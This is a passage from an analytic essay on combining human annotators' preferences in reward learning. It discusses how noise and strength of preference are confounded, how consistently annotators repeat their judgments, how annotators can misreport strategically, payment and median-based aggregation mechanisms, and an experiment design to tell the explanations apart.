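Stated values are also noisy. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines comparisons between people's choices and the values they state. Suppose some people think a mug is worth more than $5 and others think it is worth less. If the first group is noisier when stating values and the second is noisier when choosing, the mug will look more popular in the choices than in the stated values, although nobody's preference has changed. The paper rules out such cases by assuming that preferences are independent of noise.

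Assuming that annotators' noise is uncorrelated with their preferences is natural when the aim is to measure those preferences, but it doesn't help determine whether the raw sum is distorted. In a large group, the distortion comes entirely from that correlation, so the assumption already implies that there is none.

### The dispute over scale and taste

Economists who study transport and consumer choice have argued about the same problem for years. They call the inverse temperature "scale" and the utility coefficients "tastes". They usually use a hierarchical model, which is fitted to everyone's choices together and assumes that each person's coefficients come from a common distribution. The best known is the mixed logit, whose coefficients vary randomly from person to person. *MixDPO* (2026) uses the mixed logit in language-model training to model how strong people's preferences are.

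In 2010 Denzil Fiebig and colleagues implemented a version called the generalized multinomial logit. It multiplies all of a person's coefficients by a random number specific to that person, which is meant to represent scale, and also lets the coefficients vary separately to represent taste. Researchers often found that models of this kind fitted better than a simpler mixed logit. Some concluded that people's tastes are more alike than economists had thought, and that most of the variation is in scale.

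Hess and Rose replied in 2012 that this reading is mistaken. A model can estimate only the distribution of the product of scale and taste, and any such distribution can be split between the two in more than one way. If scale and taste are both lognormal, for example, their logarithms add up, so a variance of 0.5 in the logarithm of a coefficient could be 0.4 from scale and 0.1 from taste, or the reverse. They argue that the generalized model fits people's choices better because multiplying two random numbers produces a more flexible distribution, which improves the fit whatever causes the variation.

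Correlation between coefficients doesn't separate scale from preference either. Scale multiplies all of a person's coefficients, so differences in scale make them rise and fall together, and defenders of the generalized model could cite this shared movement as evidence of scale. Hess and Train respond that coefficients can move together for other reasons. Buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, while people who dislike borrowing may want rebates and avoid the financing. If the correlation between the two coefficients is 0.3, we can't tell how much of it comes from each of these tendencies and how much comes from scale.

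Nearly all applications of the generalized model assume that there are no such habits. A mixed logit with 23 coefficients, the number of features in the Moral Machine system, can have 253 separate correlations, but the generalized model usually explains all of them with one parameter, which then absorbs every kind of correlation in the data. According to Hess and Train, even if the simpler model fits as well as the full one, this shows only that the correlations are consistent with scale being their only cause.

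Their argument is convincing, and it applies directly to annotators. An annotator with large coefficients on accuracy, clarity and brevity might read carefully or might care a lot about all three, and how much a hierarchical model attributes to each explanation depends on the distributions the analyst assumed. The model is still useful for predicting choices, since predictions depend only on the product of consistency and strength of preference.

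Hess and Rose do not extend their criticism to an older line of work that includes a 1993 paper by Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere. In that work, scale depends on things researchers measure, such as a person's characteristics or the setting of the choice. But Hess and Rose warn that tastes may also vary with those characteristics, in which case the model will count differences in taste as differences in scale.

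Reward learning runs a serious risk of mistaking strong preferences for reliability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes scale depend on information about the annotator and interprets that scale as rationality or expertise. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates a reliability for each worker, but assumes that all workers share one set of rewards. If patients with an illness have firmer preferences about answers on that illness, a model that allows people to differ only in reliability will record them as more expert.

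An analyst could reduce the risk by changing the noise deliberately. Suppose the same annotators work under time pressure on randomly chosen days, and their fitted rewards are half as spread out on those days. Time pressure presumably doesn't change how much they care about the answers, so it must have halved their inverse temperature. This identifies the effect of the pressure, but an annotator's ordinary inverse temperature remains unknown. Hess and Rose also think it should be possible to separate noise from strength of preference when scale affects a second set of measurements besides the choices. Response times and anchor pairs are meant to provide such measurements.

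### Whose unit of utility?

Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly, and an analyst learned that annotators 1 and 2 both have an inverse temperature of 2. That comparison already assumes that a unit of utility is the same size for both annotators, because inverse temperature is measured per unit of utility. If the analyst measured annotator 2's utility in units twice as large, all of annotator 2's utilities would halve and their inverse temperature would be 4, but they would make the same choices at the same speed. The analyst can therefore attribute any remaining difference in reward spread to strength of preference only by assuming that the units are the same size.

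Echenique and colleagues recognize that adding up utilities requires comparing them between people. They cite a 1977 result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who traced Arrow's impossibility theorem to the assumption that different people's utilities can't be compared, and they offer response times as the missing measure of intensity. Response times do measure intensity, but in units of the fluctuations in each person's own evidence. Adding up the results requires treating these units as equal for everyone, much as Edgeworth treated just-noticeable increments of pleasure as equal.

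Anchor pairs let people argue about the decision using a concrete case, such as an answer with its last paragraph missing. They can ask whether anyone has a reason to mind the omission more than anyone else does. If they agree that nobody does, adding up the normalized rewards would make sense to them. But a blind annotator who had to listen to the whole answer before finding that it breaks off might disagree, and no number of further comparisons would show whether the annotator is right.

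## Why some annotators are more consistent, and whether consistency can be faked

Pairwise choices can't show whether an annotator is consistent because they care a lot or because they make few errors. Studies that show people the same comparison twice can still help narrow down the cause by identifying what tends to accompany consistency. If consistent people mostly care more, the raw sum weights them roughly in line with view one. If they are mostly more accurate, the case for view two is stronger. If they are following a habit, such as always picking the longer answer, neither view justifies the extra weight.

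### How often people repeat their answers

The most direct measurement of how consistently people judge language-model answers comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

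An annotator who independently picks one of two answers with probability p on each occasion gives the same answer both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². This gives a rough conversion from repeat rates to fitted rewards.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Implied choice rate | Implied fitted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71% | 0.88 |
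| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85% | 1.70 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 80% | 1.39 |

(The last two columns treat every failure to repeat as a reversal, although some people may have switched to "about the same".)

On these figures, a preference that people call large gets about twice the fitted difference of one they call slight, as view one requires. But the evidence is thin. The 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, even before accounting for all the repeats coming from ten people. The gap is also between different judgments by the same people, so it doesn't show that people who care more are more consistent. And an answer may seem much better because the pair is easy to judge. The researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences, so people may be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

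Ratings of harmful prompts in PluriHarms show similar instability. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores people gave to different wordings of essentially the same request. In 71% of 281 cases the two scores were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

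For the chatbot ratings in PRISM, the same paper reports inconsistency in 20% of 683 near-identical pairs and 55% of 43,933 similar pairs. The larger set probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to rate differently, so the 20% figure is a better guide to how inconsistent annotators are.

Experts contradict themselves too, and how often depends on what they are judging. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts tagged errors in machine-written descriptions of video clips, and saw 30 of the clips twice. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between first and second tags was 0.66 for phrasing borrowed from English but only 0.19 for missing names. These values are uncertain because some error types occurred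 fewer than thirty times, but a single reliability score per expert would hide a lot of variation.

### Disagreeing with oneself and with others

Few preference datasets keep each person's answer when several people judge the same pair, and those that do rarely ask anyone to judge a pair twice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two that keep each answer. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of 12,000. After leaving out pairs that drew only ties and slight preferences, the study found that people preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

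They then read samples of these disagreements to find likely reasons. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and factual errors or garbled output in only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, not mistakes.

That is plausible, but the frequency of disagreement can't establish it, because nobody judged the same pair twice. Suppose four people share a preference and each picks the better answer 80% of the time, the rate implied by the three-day retest. They would still split on 59% of pairs, more than either dataset shows. The argument for taste therefore depends on the reasons the researchers found for the disagreement. But a difference in length can make an undecided person waver as well as divide people with firm tastes.

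Showing annotators the same items again can separate the two. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two model answers were and saw some pairs again much later, in reverse order. The paper reports that individuals were highly stable, but agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each annotator apparently had a steady standard, but the standards differed. In a model with common scores, such people would wrongly appear unreliable, as the firm minority does in view two.

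Expertise doesn't remove disagreement either. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two screened experts and two crowdworkers judged each MultiPref pair, and the two experts disagreed with each other half the time. Yet the experts and the crowdworkers ranked the six models in the dataset identically. Giving the experts more weight wouldn't have changed that leaderboard, because any weighted average of two groups' scores keeps a ranking they share. It could still have changed which answer won on many individual prompts.

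### Habits that change the weight

Inattention makes annotators less consistent, and it shrinks the fitted reward difference most for people with clear preferences. An annotator who would pick A 99% of the time, but clicks at random on one comparison in ten, picks it 94% of the time, and their fitted difference drops from 4.60 to 2.77. For someone who would pick A 75% of the time, the same lapses lower the difference only from 1.10 to 0.97. Fatigue should have a similar effect towards the end of a long session, and an analyst could measure it by repeating some pairs early and late. Inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Ghafouri and colleagues still found inconsistencies among people who passed attention checks.

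How people use the answer scale also matters. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% across people rating aesthetic quality. A wide spread of ratings can therefore reflect a tendency to use the ends of the scale. Pairwise comparisons reduced the variation, but the share of ties still ranged from 0% to 26%.

Ties can affect an annotator's weight. Suppose an annotator favours A in 60 comparisons, favours B in 20 and can't decide in another 20. If they mark the last 20 as ties and the analyst drops those comparisons, A wins 60 out of 80 and the fitted difference is 1.10. If they guess instead, A wins about 70 out of 100 and the difference is 0.85. Marking ties therefore gives them 30% more weight than guessing, although their preferences are the same.

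Annotators can be most consistent with the least effort by following a simple rule. An annotator who picks the longer answer 99% of the time gets a fitted difference more than three times the 1.39 implied for the retest participants, who were judging answers to their own questions. This annotator may really prefer detail, since Zhang and colleagues found that people often differ on length, or may just want to finish quickly. Repeating the question won't distinguish these motives, but adding padding to the longer answer or removing padding from it might.

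### Do some groups get more weight?

If consistency differs by education, age or language, the raw sum gives more weight to the more consistent groups. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such differences among 97 annotators in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by kind of harm and compared how much each person's ratings varied within each kind with how much they varied within random sets of prompts the same person had rated. Education, age, income, race, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences between people on this measure.

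This is mildly reassuring, but the measure doesn't test whether people repeat their answers. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts about the same kind of harm will look inconsistent on it. The estimates also don't rule out a real gap. For education, the 95% interval extends to 0.026 per step. Across five steps that would be 0.13, which is more than the typical difference between annotators (about 0.09).

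In the same analysis, the kind of harm explained over four times as much variance in inconsistency as the annotator's identity did. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because everyone will look consistent on a category whose prompts are all equally severe. The result still supports the suspicion in view four that no single number per person can correct the weights.

The analysis didn't include first language or reading speed, which matter more for long model answers than for short prompts. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Abercrombie and colleagues on how a second language affects self-agreement in hate-speech labelling. Multilingual annotation needs this kind of evidence. Tests on language-model data also can't show whether group differences appear in surveys about health care or transport, where the tasks and the people are different.

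Even a modest gap in consistency would affect the result. Suppose people reading in their first language pick their favourite answer 90% of the time and people reading in a second language pick theirs 80% of the time. Shown the same pair twice, the first group would repeat their choice 82% of the time and the second group 68%. Each first-language reader would then count as much as 1.6 second-language readers. If the second group also preferred plainer answers, the raw sum would favour complicated answers more than an equal weighting would.

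### Feigned certainty

An annotator can gain weight in the raw sum without misstating their order of preference. Someone who honestly picks A 75% of the time can make their weight 4.2 times as large by picking A 99% of the time. They need no statistical knowledge to do this, because they only have to choose a favourite and stick to it.

In the example with three annotators and three options, annotator 2 could single-handedly change the winner to C by answering as though their inverse temperature were 6 instead of 2. The raw sums would then be 6 for A, 7.4 for B and 8 for C. Annotator 1 could respond by answering even more firmly. If all three ended up picking their favourite in every comparison, with the same number of answers and the same regularizer, their fitted rewards would have equal spreads, B would lie exactly halfway between each annotator's best and worst options, and C would win.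 The weights would then be equal, but all information about how strongly each annotator prefers one option to another would be lost.

Annotators may have reasons to fake consistency other than influencing a model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes having annotators label some items twice and basing their pay on how often they agree with themselves. This encourages careful work, but it also pays people to remember their answers or follow a rule. If the developer then adds up separately fitted rewards, the pay scheme also changes how much weight each annotator's preferences get.

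Annotators can also game methods that estimate reliability from agreement with others. They can agree with the majority on questions they don't care about, earn a high reliability score, and so give their answers more weight on the questions they do care about. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that methods that adjust weights as answers arrive mostly assume honest reports.

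Pooled fits limit the gain from certainty but don't remove it. As with average win rates, an annotator who picks their preferred option 99% of the time instead of 75% has roughly twice the influence between two options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that pooling behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each option it beats, and that annotators can gain by misreporting. With more than two options, the classic way to do this is to rank the strongest rival last.

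### Charging people for their influence

Chanwoo Park and colleagues analyse strategic reporting in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, where annotators report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. Their example uses a cautious rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1.

One annotator gives the first answer 60%, and everyone else gives it 20%. The lowest probability anyone gives is 20% for the first answer and 40% for the second, so the group's figure for the first answer is 20/(20 + 40), or one third. If the lone annotator claims 87% instead, the lowest probabilities become 20% and 13%, and the group's figure rises to the 60% that annotator wanted.

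Another rule in the paper, closer to the raw sum, takes the geometric mean of the reported probabilities and rescales it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the same as averaging everyone's fitted rewards. If one annotator reports 60% and two report 20%, the result is 31%. The first annotator would have to claim 98% to raise it to 60%.

To remove the temptation, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which economists designed for auctions and public projects. The system picks the group opinion with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Each annotator then pays

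(the others' total distance from the chosen opinion) − (the smallest total distance the others could have had)

The second term doesn't depend on the annotator's own report. The rest of their loss is their own distance from the result plus everyone else's. If they report honestly, the system minimizes exactly this total, so no other report can leave them better off.

For the geometric mean, the right distance is a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With honest reports, the annotator at 60% has a distance of 0.17 from the result and pays a charge of 0.07, for a total loss of 0.24. Claiming 98% reduces the distance to 0 but raises the charge, and so the total loss, to 0.76.

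The mechanism needs a charge that annotators weigh against the outcome. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could levy it as a tax or that a company could adjust annotators' pay. But a charge that deters a poor annotator may mean little to a rich one. More importantly for the raw sum, the charge stops people from faking certainty but leaves extra weight with those who really are consistent. An annotator who honestly reports 95% after careful reading still outweighs two who honestly report 25%.

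### Medians instead of payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a method that needs no payments. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Existing methods that combine several people's rewards are not strategyproof, including one that maximizes the average of separately fitted rewards. In the worst case, a single annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating their preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

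They also prove that with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly when everyone else disagrees with that person, and the second does badly when nobody likes either option.

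They therefore settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method fits each annotator's coefficients separately, then takes the median of each coefficient across annotators instead of the average. To allow for estimation error, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians compatible with the data. The guarantee requires that the policy can vary each feature independently. This is a strong condition for text, because longer answers are usually also more detailed. Under this condition, the most an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks as each annotator gives more answers.

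Medians work well against feigned certainty. When one annotator picks A 95% of the time and two pick B 75% of the time, the median fitted difference is −1.10, so B wins. It stays at −1.10 if the lone annotator picks A 99.9% of the time. But it also stays there if that annotator is the only one with the illness that the answers are about, because the median doesn't depend on how far anyone is from the middle, whatever the reason.

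These papers prove theorems and construct examples, but they don't show that annotators behave this way in practice. A crowdworker paid by the task may not care how the model turns out. The risk is greater when a developer invites the public to shape a model's answers on a political question, because participants then have a reason to want a particular result.

### What rescaling prevents, and what it doesn't

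Dividing by the range or the standard deviation removes the simplest incentive to fake consistency, because answering more firmly on every pair no longer adds weight. Shrinkage restores a little of that incentive, but no annotator's weight can exceed one full vote.

Temperature normalization has the opposite problem. It divides by each annotator's consistency on anchor pairs, so an annotator can gain weight by answering those pairs badly. If annotator 2's rate on an anchor pair drops from 73% to 62%, their estimated inverse temperature halves and their weight doubles. The analyst therefore has to keep the anchor pairs secret.

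Rescaling also leaves annotators free to change the spacing between options on their scale. In the main example, C wins with a total of 2 after dividing by the range. Annotator 1 likes C least and can't make A win, but can make B win by moving it from 30% to 65% of the way up their scale, which raises B's total to 2.05. To do this, annotator 1 would pick B over C 98% of the time instead of 86%, and A over B 89% of the time instead of 98.5%. Their order of preference would still be A, B, C, so checking the order wouldn't reveal the change.

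Another trick is to hide a strong dislike. When the set includes the offensive answer D and annotators 2 and 3 report honestly, their dislike of D takes up most of their range, and A wins. If they instead choose between A and D at random, as though the two were equally bad, their full range applies to the difference between A and C, and C wins. They can lie without risk because nobody else likes D enough for it to win. Rescaling therefore gives annotators a reason to hide their strongest objections, which a developer would very much want to know.

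### An experiment on stakes, skill and effort

One experiment could test the main explanations separately. A researcher could recruit 400 people, half of them with diabetes, and have each compare 20 pairs of answers about diabetes and 20 about travel. A week later, everyone would see each pair again with the two answers swapped. In half the diabetes pairs, one answer would contain an error that a doctor could confirm.

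The researcher would randomly assign people to four equal groups. The first would get a short lesson on spotting medical errors, which raises skill. The second would be told that, for the next month, an assistant will answer their own questions in the style they choose, which raises the stakes. The third would work under a time limit, and the fourth would do the task as usual. Each group would produce 2,000 repeats on diabetes, enough to estimate the difference between two groups' repeat rates with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The error would be somewhat larger after allowing for similar answers from the same person.

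If view one is right, people with diabetes will repeat their choices more often than others on the diabetes pairs, but not on the travel pairs, even when neither answer contains an error. Raising the stakes should have a similar effect. If view two is right, the people who spot the most errors will be the most consistent, and the lesson will improve both. If the same people are consistent on both subjects regardless of illness or accuracy, and the time limit lowers everyone's consistency, then general reading habits are the more likely cause and rescaling loses little. If a person's consistency on one subject barely predicts their consistency on the other, a single correction per person won't work, which favours view four.

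The interface could affect the results, so the researcher should test more than one. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) compares rating procedures for translation, partly by how closely raters reproduce their own scores.

Raising the stakes may also make people read more carefully, in which case they would become more consistent for both reasons. If people in the high-stakes group took longer to respond and were more consistent, more careful reading would probably explain at least part of the change.
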